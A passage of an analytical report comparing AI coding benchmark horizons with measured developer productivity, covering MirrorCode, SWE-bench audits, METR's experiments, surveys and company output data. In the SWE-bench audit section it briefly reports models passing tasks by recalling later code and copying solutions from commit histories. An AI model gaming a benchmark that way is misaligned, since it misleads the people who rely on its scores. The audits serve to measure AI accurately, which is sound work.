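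These are one researcher's judgements. His estimate for easy-to-verify tasks draws on his own projects, other demonstrations, and results from METR and Epoch AI that were unpublished at the time. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he considers one well above 100 plausible. He gives no data for the company tasks, so his view that the factor is not growing rapidly there is only an impression.

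If he is right about the company tasks, usefulness at AI companies follows METR's benchmark closely. If progress has accelerated, a stable factor would even mean that the lag is shrinking.

If easy-to-verify tasks are the benchmark instead, horizons on company tasks are 40 to 60 times shorter, a lag of 21 to 24 months, and Greenblatt's reasoning implies that this lag will grow. He argues that once an AI can notice and repair most of its mistakes, extra length adds little difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. He thinks this has already begun on easy-to-verify tasks. In March 2026 he estimated the horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, and expected it to reach years or decades by the end of the year.

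So his estimates fit a constant or shrinking lag behind METR's suite and a growing lag behind easy-to-verify benchmarks. The 4 was an expectation, not an earlier measurement, so the jump from 4 to 20 is not itself evidence of growth. His figures are also for 50% success. He expected the 90% horizon on easy-to-verify tasks to be more like hours or days than months at the end of 2026.

### Rebuilding whole programs

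The clearest published example of easy-to-verify work is MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results for METR, which funded the project and developed it with Epoch AI. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, data tools and language interpreters. For each one, hundreds or thousands of tests check that the new program's output exactly matches the original's.

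The AI can run about two thirds of these tests any number of times while it works. The rest stay hidden so that it can't pass by storing a list of the expected outputs. It therefore starts with a precise specification and a nearly complete grader, which programmers rarely have at work.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes the job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The model took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. In 40-hour weeks, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, or 7 to 57 times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's suite. That range includes Greenblatt's factor of 20, but it isn't independent confirmation, since he drew on early results from this project. One finished program also doesn't establish a 50% horizon.

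Other programs gave similar results. According to the MirrorCode paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored over 99%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% in mid-2026, but every model still failed on the most complex tasks.

The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI checked whether they had memorized it. The models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did seem to remember. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

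MirrorCode was also meant to help METR measure longer horizons. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a reply on METR's behalf acknowledged that MirrorCode's tasks had turned out less representative of METR's existing suite, and that AI had partly saturated the benchmark during development. Adding such tasks to the suite would lengthen the measured horizon even though the AI had not changed. A forecaster comparing the new horizon with developers' experience would then see a wider gap.

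### Two harder benchmarks with different results

Another approach is to use a harder benchmark as a stand-in for real work and see whether scores on it follow scores on the easier one. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, compared with Verified's 500, all in Python.

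Scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Scores on the harder benchmark almost reached the level of those on the easier one. At face value, this is strong evidence that longer and more complicated tasks only delay AI.

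Results are less encouraging on a second harder benchmark, *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025). The AI must turn one release of a Python project into the next, working from the release notes. On average, each of the 48 tasks requires changes to 21 files, and the result must pass 874 tests. The table compares OpenAI's models on both benchmarks, with SWE-EVO results from an agent program called SWE-agent.

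| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-EVO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 21.6% | 6.3% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 39.6% | 10.4% | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 58.4% | 6.3% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.0% | 20.8% | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 72.8% | 22.9% | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | not reported | 25.0% | – |

The gap in points is a poor guide, but the lag in time also seems to grow. GPT-5 scored about the same on SWE-EVO as GPT-4o had scored on Verified nine months earlier. The lag is about 12 months for GPT-5.2 and nearly 15 for GPT-5.4. It is growing almost as fast as time passes, as it would if there were a ceiling.

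However, these three models completed 10, 11 and 12 of the 48 tasks, so the apparent ceiling is based on differences of one or two tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 14.9% to 38.8%, and a score at the top of that range would cut its lag to about 11 months. The choice of agent program can also affect scores more than a generation of model improvements. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, completed 19 tasks with SWE-agent and 2 with another program, OpenHands. Its 39.6% with SWE-agent is well above the 25% that Le and colleagues report as the best result.

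The limits on the agents may explain part of the contrast with MirrorCode. Le and colleagues stopped each agent after 100 steps, while one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The instructions also differ. A language model classified more than 60% of GPT-5's failures as trouble following the release notes. MirrorCode largely avoids this problem by supplying a working copy of the program. Nobody has checked the labels against human judgement, but they suggest that interpreting the request causes more trouble than writing a lot of code.

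### Broken tests and remembered answers

OpenAI's audits cast doubt on the scores for both Verified and Pro. For Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

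About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If they were impossible to solve, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%, so the slowdown near 80% on Verified is weak evidence of the limits of AI.

Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In its reasoning on one task, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced an option called edit_only, which the tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. OpenAI also tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized answers. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

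OpenAI then recommended Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

Those figures make the best score on Pro look suspiciously high. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was lenient tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Another 25% or so have faults that tend to make correct solutions fail, yet the best model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. It may have made lucky guesses, since a broken task isn't necessarily impossible, or it may have had access to the answers. OpenAI found far less memorisation on Pro than on Verified. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test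 is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes).

Exposure to the answers alone could produce a widening gap. Suppose an AI can solve 50% of a benchmark's tasks unaided and remembers the answers to 10% of all tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It scores 55%, because it also remembers the answers to a tenth of the tasks it can't solve. Its successor can solve 60% unaided and remembers 50%, so it scores 80%. The score has risen by 25 points, but actual ability has risen by only 10. On new tasks of the same kind, the second model would score 60%, and a researcher might conclude that performance on real work was falling behind, even though the AI had no particular weakness there.

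This is still a persistent gap for someone who extrapolates the public score, but the remedy is to write new, private tasks rather than wait for AI with better judgement. Tests that reject correct solutions have the opposite effect, because they lower the strongest models' scores most. Real-world usefulness can then seem to catch up only because those models have few fairly graded tasks left to solve.

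OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure adds, so its audits don't show how much of the gap exposure explains. Exposure may also raise scores on METR's suite. Witkin matched 35 of the suite's task families to an earlier METR list and found that 21 had public tasks or public solutions. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7, which is about three months of progress at a 4-month doubling time. That is a large part of the 4 to 6 months that Greenblatt estimates separate METR's suite from company work. But the public tasks may also be easier for AI for reasons other than exposure.

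### Progress before the first success

Pass-or-fail grading can also hide progress on difficult work. One researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at writing code to repeat an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, with one arguing for a wrong answer. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six in total. The researcher scored each attempt against 14 requirements for a correct version.

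Almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 was correct all three times. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before the overall verdict changed, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when judged only by complete successes. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a genuine version of the debate, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners.

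The earlier example of a change that must meet eight requirements follows this pattern. SWE-EVO could hide progress in the same way, because a single failed test makes the whole task a failure. Le and colleagues therefore also report the share of required fixes that an agent completes without breaking anything else. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each completed one task with OpenHands, but GPT-4.1 scored 4.7% on this measure and gpt-oss-120b scored 2.1%.

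The reproduction test covers only one task, which AI eventually mastered, so it can't show how often partial progress stops short of success. The paper had also been public for years, so later models may have seen more code and discussion related to it. A stronger test would use the same kind of scoring to track the next few generations of models on several tasks that no model can yet complete.

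## Developers' speed in experiments and in their own reports

In all of these comparisons, the AI works alone, so only studies of people at work can show whether better models save them time. METR has run two such randomised experiments, one in early 2025 and another that began that August.

### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier experiment. The 16 developers recruited had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7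 Sonnet.

The developers had to define their tasks before the coin flip because AI can change how people divide up their work. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, and a developer can produce more of both without getting more done, for example by splitting one change into several pull requests.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. With AI they took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 1/1.19 = 0.84. The simple ratio of average times gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

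Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

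Screen recordings of 74 tasks suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which could explain why slower work felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

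Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five in their data. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The researchers therefore warn against generalising, and think AI may well have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code at the time.

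Inexperience with Cursor did not clearly cause the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against slow adoption as the explanation, at least for habits that people can change within a few weeks.

### The second round

For the experiment that began in August 2025, METR brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, including some smaller and newer projects. The table compares the results, which METR (2026) published in February. The last column converts the change in time into uplift.

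| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The original developers' result went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly states that it stayed essentially unchanged. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown.

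Neither late-2025 result rules out zero effect, but the change since early 2025 is clearer. The returning developers' uplift was 1.45 times the original figure, with an interval from about 1.05 to 2.0 if the errors in the two experiments are independent. This is fairly good evidence that AI had become more useful to these developers, although it compares 10 people with a group of 16.

As a group, the new developers gained less from AI than the returning developers, even though some of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where AI should have helped more. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. It could also come from which developers agreed to take part and which tasks they chose.

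### Why developers and tasks dropped out

METR considers the late-2025 figures unreliable and probably too low. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. By then many open-source developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code, and a growing share were unwilling to work without AI. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI, so the experiment lost the developers most likely to benefit from it.

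Developers who joined could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because random assignment might rule out AI.

A made-up example shows how much this can hide. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with AI, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the experiment finds a saving of 5%. (The 66% may be too high as a measure of benefit, since without AI the developer might never have started the 20-hour tasks.)

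Some tasks were also lost after they had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have dropped out because of the pay rather than a higher opinion of AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason. The pay cut still makes the experiments harder to compare, because people who will work for $50 an hour may differ from those who want $150.

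Agents also made developers' time harder to record. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes on a task and needs 10 minutes of the developer's attention, and the developer does unrelated work for the other 30. If the developer records 40 minutes, the experiment counts four times as much work as the task required. Some developers told METR they had trouble reporting their time for this reason. Others said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation in one. METR judged both problems less serious than the missing people and tasks.

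### How much the missing work could change the result

The size of the bias depends on whether developers know which tasks AI helps with. In early 2025 they were wrong about its average effect, so the tasks they held back may not be the ones with the largest gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examines this using METR's published data.

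TFD found that AI reduced task time by 6% across all developers. On tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, the reduction was 12%, compared with 5% on the others, so the developers were somewhat able to predict where AI would help more. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose one that gave a large difference, so the real difference may be smaller.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% reduction. The method pulls individual estimates towards the average, so some developers may have gained more than that.

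To roughly estimate the effect of dropout, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been similar to the highest in the data. This gives an overall reduction in time of about 20%, an uplift of 1.25. TFD chose these assumptions to favour large speedups and does not present the figure as a best guess.

For the true uplift to be 2, AI would have to speed up the missing work far more than the work METR observed. If half of the work is missing and the observed half takes 6% less time, the missing half would have to take about 73% less, an uplift of almost 4, when the two halves are averaged on the logarithmic scale that TFD used. METR thinks that only a minority of tasks and developers are missing. If so, the required uplift is higher still. Such an uplift is possible, since some developers report tasks that AI does ten times faster, but the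 experiment provides no direct evidence of it.

### What the two experiments say about the gap

Between the two experiments, benchmark horizons grew about fivefold, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In a blog post on AI coding tools, Dubach compares the experiments with a larger rise, to 719 minutes (about 12 hours), but that is the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only in February 2026.

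There is no agreed way to convert a horizon into an uplift, but the simple formula used earlier gives a rough estimate. If describing a task and checking the result take a fixed share of the time the task takes by hand, each additional percentage point of success saves 1% of that time. Time with AI fell by 37 points between early 2025 and the returning developers' result, from 119% to 82% of the time by hand.

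If METR's success curve has a slope of 1, a fivefold longer horizon multiplies the odds of success by five. This can raise the success rate by at most 38 percentage points, from 31% to 69%. The measured improvement is therefore about as large as it could be if the real-work horizon had grown as fast as the benchmark horizon. If it had doubled only every seven months, it would have grown 2.4-fold in the nine months between the two Claude models, and the success rate could have risen by at most 22 points.

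At face value this favours a constant lag, but the interval for the 37 points runs from about 7 to 67, which is also compatible with slower growth. The calculation also assumes that the time spent on describing and checking stayed fixed, and agents may have reduced it.

Older studies cannot extend METR's series backwards. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers using AI finished a simple web server 56% faster. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments in which output rose by an average of 26%, and notes that this research examined code completion and chat tools, not agents. The older studies probably found larger gains than METR did in early 2025 because they used easier tasks, different kinds of developers or different measures of output, rather than because uplift fell after 2023 while the models were improving.

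### Trials with newer tools

Few randomised trials have used the AI tools of 2026. METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller research updates, included no new uplift experiments as of mid-November.

*(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomised study by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, was published in July 2026 but used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In the study, 54 computer science students programmed a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend their programs without the agent, those who had used it did little better than the others.

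METR's experiments would miss such an effect because they time each task separately. One reason AI slowed developers down in early 2025 was that they knew their projects well. If agents write more of the code, developers will know it less well, and measured uplift could rise partly because working by hand has become slower. But the students had never seen the program before, so the study can't show how quickly experienced developers would lose their knowledge.

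In August 2026, Bennett and colleagues ran a far larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026). They randomised 6,806 employees of an IT services firm based in India and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group worked without AI. Another had GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and a third could also use the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Each participant had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in an application whose code the firm had never published. The trial registry entry, dated 10 August, describes the design but contains no results.

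This design solves two of METR's problems. Participants could not choose their tasks, and the firm had removed their usual access to AI tools. They also worked in one day-long session, so they had less opportunity to drop out. METR had listed fixed tasks and randomisation by developer among its options for future experiments.

The trial could also provide the missing evidence on how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Bennett and colleagues planned to run the same models on the same tasks without a human, to compare the stronger models' advantage when working alone with their advantage when helping people. Half of the tasks are given as precise specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a colleague who is not a programmer. The researchers predict that AI will help less with the interview tasks, and that this difference will be larger for the stronger AI. If they are right, some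 of what stronger models gain on precisely specified tasks does not carry over to vaguer ones, which fits the persistent-gap model.

The results will probably understate how much AI helps on typical tasks, because Bennett and colleagues removed the tasks that the best model solved on its first attempt. They also grade the code with hidden tests, so the trial won't show whether a maintainer would accept the code.

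### What workers report

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments, and they include people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how much more valuable AI made their work, as well as how much faster, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

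By the respondents' median estimates, AI multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question about value was worded. In one version, they were asked how long it would have taken to produce work of the same value without AI. In another, they were asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. A headline figure from such a survey therefore depends heavily on which question it comes from.

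METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers at the same time, so the trend relies on memory and expectation. The 2025 figure is at least plausible as a record of what people believed then, since developers' forecasts in the early-2025 experiment implied an uplift of 1.32 and their later estimates implied 1.25.

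Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had each given at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they adjusted their answers because of its earlier finding, though their work may also differ from that of other respondents.

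The table lists what Anthropic's staff reported in several of the company's own surveys. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes the August 2025 survey, and METR gives the sample sizes for the later ones.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5 |
| February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | fewer than 20 | median 2, mean 2.5 |
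| April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | 4 (geometric mean) |

Some forecasters read the staff surveys as a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Starting from the 1.5 in the table gives a smaller rise over eight months. The choice affects extrapolations of the gain over working without AI (uplift minus 1), which grows twelvefold from 1.25 but sixfold from 1.5. The surveys also used different groups of staff, and the one on Claude Opus 4.6 was so small that a few enthusiasts could have changed the average. Individual answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times.

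It is also unclear what staff meant by the fourfold figure reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. On one natural reading, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into each hour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered that very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was a factor of 1.55 for Mythos, compared with about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa (2026) infers from the amount of code the company merges that the uplift from coding agents exceeds a factor of 2, though others at METR disagree.

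Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower estimate than his staff. On a podcast in February 2026, he said coding models gave the company a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. Both estimates can be right, since a company that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. In both Amodei's account and the surveys, the reported gain grew severalfold within months.

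### Estimates from transcripts

Transcripts of people's work with AI offer another way to estimate uplift. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. Deng divided these estimates by the time each person had spent and got time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

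She measured the time spent by counting the 10-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Messages at 9:02, 9:05 and 9:31 would count as 20 minutes. This method counts time only once when a person runs several agents at the same time, which METR's experiments could not do reliably. It leaves out longer stretches of reading and checking without typing, so some of the estimated savings may be too high.

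METR describes the results as a soft upper bound on uplift. The transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for treating its own estimate, based on the output of Codex engineers, as an upper bound on time saved. In a check against 34 staff estimates, the model's estimates of the time needed without AI were mostly higher. Uplift over a whole day is also lower because nobody spends all of it using Claude Code. If a researcher works four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the overall uplift is 2.5.

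The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at a time on average, and the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people, the difference in savings could come from differences in their work. But if running agents in parallel does save that much time, METR's experiments understated how much time AI could save developers who work this way, because METR assigned and timed issues one by one.

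When Deng asked several colleagues at METR how much faster Claude Code had made a day's tasks, all of them gave lower figures than her method did. In early 2025, developers had overestimated the effect of AI compared with measured times. Deng's method probably overstates the savings and METR's staff are unusually cautious, so the lower figures do not mean that people had started to underestimate the effect. They do show that an estimate from work records can be further from the truth than a person's own.

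### When a biased report still shows a trend

In early 2025, developers believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If people always overestimate by the same factor, their reports still give the right rate of growth. The reported rise from 1.3 to 2 in METR's survey would then correspond to a true rise from 0.87 to 1.34, also an increase of 54%.

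But a bias can be stable in more than one way. The same developers also underestimated the time their tasks took by 39 percentage points. They thought the tasks had taken 80% as long as they would have by hand, but the actual figure was 119%. The table applies each correction to later reports. The last row is the average estimate from staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model.

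| Reported uplift | Divided by the same factor | With 39 points added to task time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (METR's experiment, early 2025) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 (METR's survey, March 2026) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff, April 2026) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 (Anthropic staff, 2026) | 8.1 | 2.1 |

If the error in developers' reports is a constant factor, uplift at Anthropic has risen very quickly. If it is a constant number of points, the corrected uplift can never exceed about 2.6, so it will appear to level off however capable the AI becomes. METR knows of only one study, its own from early 2025, that compared reported and measured productivity for the same people on the same measure. One comparison can't show whether either kind of error is stable.

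Even a correct trend in uplift does not directly give the trend in the real-work horizon. In the earlier example of a one-hour job with ten minutes of describing and checking, the reported uplifts of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026 correspond to horizons of about 40 minutes and 2 hours. The benchmark horizon rose about twelvefold over that year, so with only a threefold rise, real work appears to be falling behind. If developers overstated their uplift by a factor of 1.5 both times, the horizons would instead be just over a minute and about 44 minutes. That is roughly a thirtyfold rise, and real work would appear to be catching up. The example is too simple to show which is true, but it shows that even a perfectly stable bias can reverse the conclusion about the gap.

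The bias could also grow. As developers do less work by hand, they may forget how quickly they worked without AI. They may take on more of the tasks AI is especially good at and judge its value from those. Running several agents could make them feel more productive, whether or not the extra work matters. Developers surveyed just after a new model comes out may also be thinking about the tasks it has made easier, before they notice what now slows them down. In each case, reported uplift would rise faster than true uplift, and usefulness could seem to keep up with the benchmark when it was falling behind.

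Publicity about the bias could have the opposite effect, if METR's staff gave low estimates because they knew of the earlier results. METR hopes to survey the same participants again, and could then compare their forecast of 2.5 for 2027 with what they report that year. That would test how well people predict their own answers. Researchers would again have to time people working with and without AI, and ask them afterwards how much it had helped, to find out whether the bias has changed.

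## Output records from companies and AI laboratories

Records of finished work don't rely on anyone's memory, don't require anyone to give up AI, and can cover thousands of people for years. But output depends on the whole process of making software, and AI may speed up only part of it. When output rises less than benchmark scores, the AI may be bad at the remaining work, or its code may be waiting for someone to review it. Both problems limit output, but a review backlog can disappear without a better model.

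### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in pull requests merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using its repositories and AI tool logs. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

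It reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The average rose 2.31-fold when counting only merged requests and including engineers' idle months.

These totals include the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 requests a month to 30 while the coworkers go from 20 to 24. The developer would probably have reached 24 anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 30/24 = 1.25.

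By this method, developers' output in April 2026 was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The gain averaged 22% over all the months since each developer started. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not yet started, give averages of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use.

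Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output rather than its cause. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending. The average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

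The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into more requests to inflate the count, as a public target can tempt them to do. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew faster than other kinds of request, and the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

The study could not show whether each new model raised output, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out while it was running. The estimated effects of the three releases were −12%, −19% and +85%, and an invented release in August 2025 had as large an estimated effect as the real ones. Everyone's use of AI was rising steeply over the same months, so the study could not separate the effect of better models from that of people's growing experience. The nine months of use that developers needed to double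 their output, by one of the less strict estimates, do not measure the lag either, because the models were also improving during that time.

### The queue for review

Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

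The extra delay for AI-written code seems to come more from waiting in a queue than from a weakness in the AI. Requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other requests of similar size in the same month. But they went through no more rounds of revision and were just as likely to be merged. Reviewers should have sent them back more often if the code had been worse. The company also reversed a smaller share of its merged changes.

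This evidence gets weaker as people review less of the code, because a high merge rate means little if nobody has read the code. He and colleagues had no data on outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

The queue got shorter because more requests bypassed human review, not because reviewers became faster. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold later fell overall, but for requests on which a person had commented, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

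A backlog in code review can make AI's usefulness appear to have reached a limit. Suppose AI lets developers write three times as much code as before, but reviewers can handle only 1.5 times as much, so merged output rises by 50%. If the next model lets developers write six times as much as before, merged output stays at the same level, even though the AI has become far more useful to the people writing code. The company could remove the limit on reviews in a day by changing its review rules, if it were willing to accept the risk.

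Another result does suggest a limit on what the AI can do. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the gain in older ones was 12%, which is not clearly different from zero. Long-lived code tends to depend on undocumented knowledge, and the slowdown METR found in early 2025 was also on large, established projects. But the company's newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the reason.

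Human review has also declined in some AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed. The median gap between these requests and those with traces of AI was 8 percentage points, but it disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the study calls fleet operators, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so AI does not fully explain this group's low review rate.

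### From lines of code to releases

After code is merged, users benefit only when the project publishes a new version. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects.

They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from 2025, edit files and run code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents take a task and submit a pull request. The table shows the average change in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

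| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 180% |
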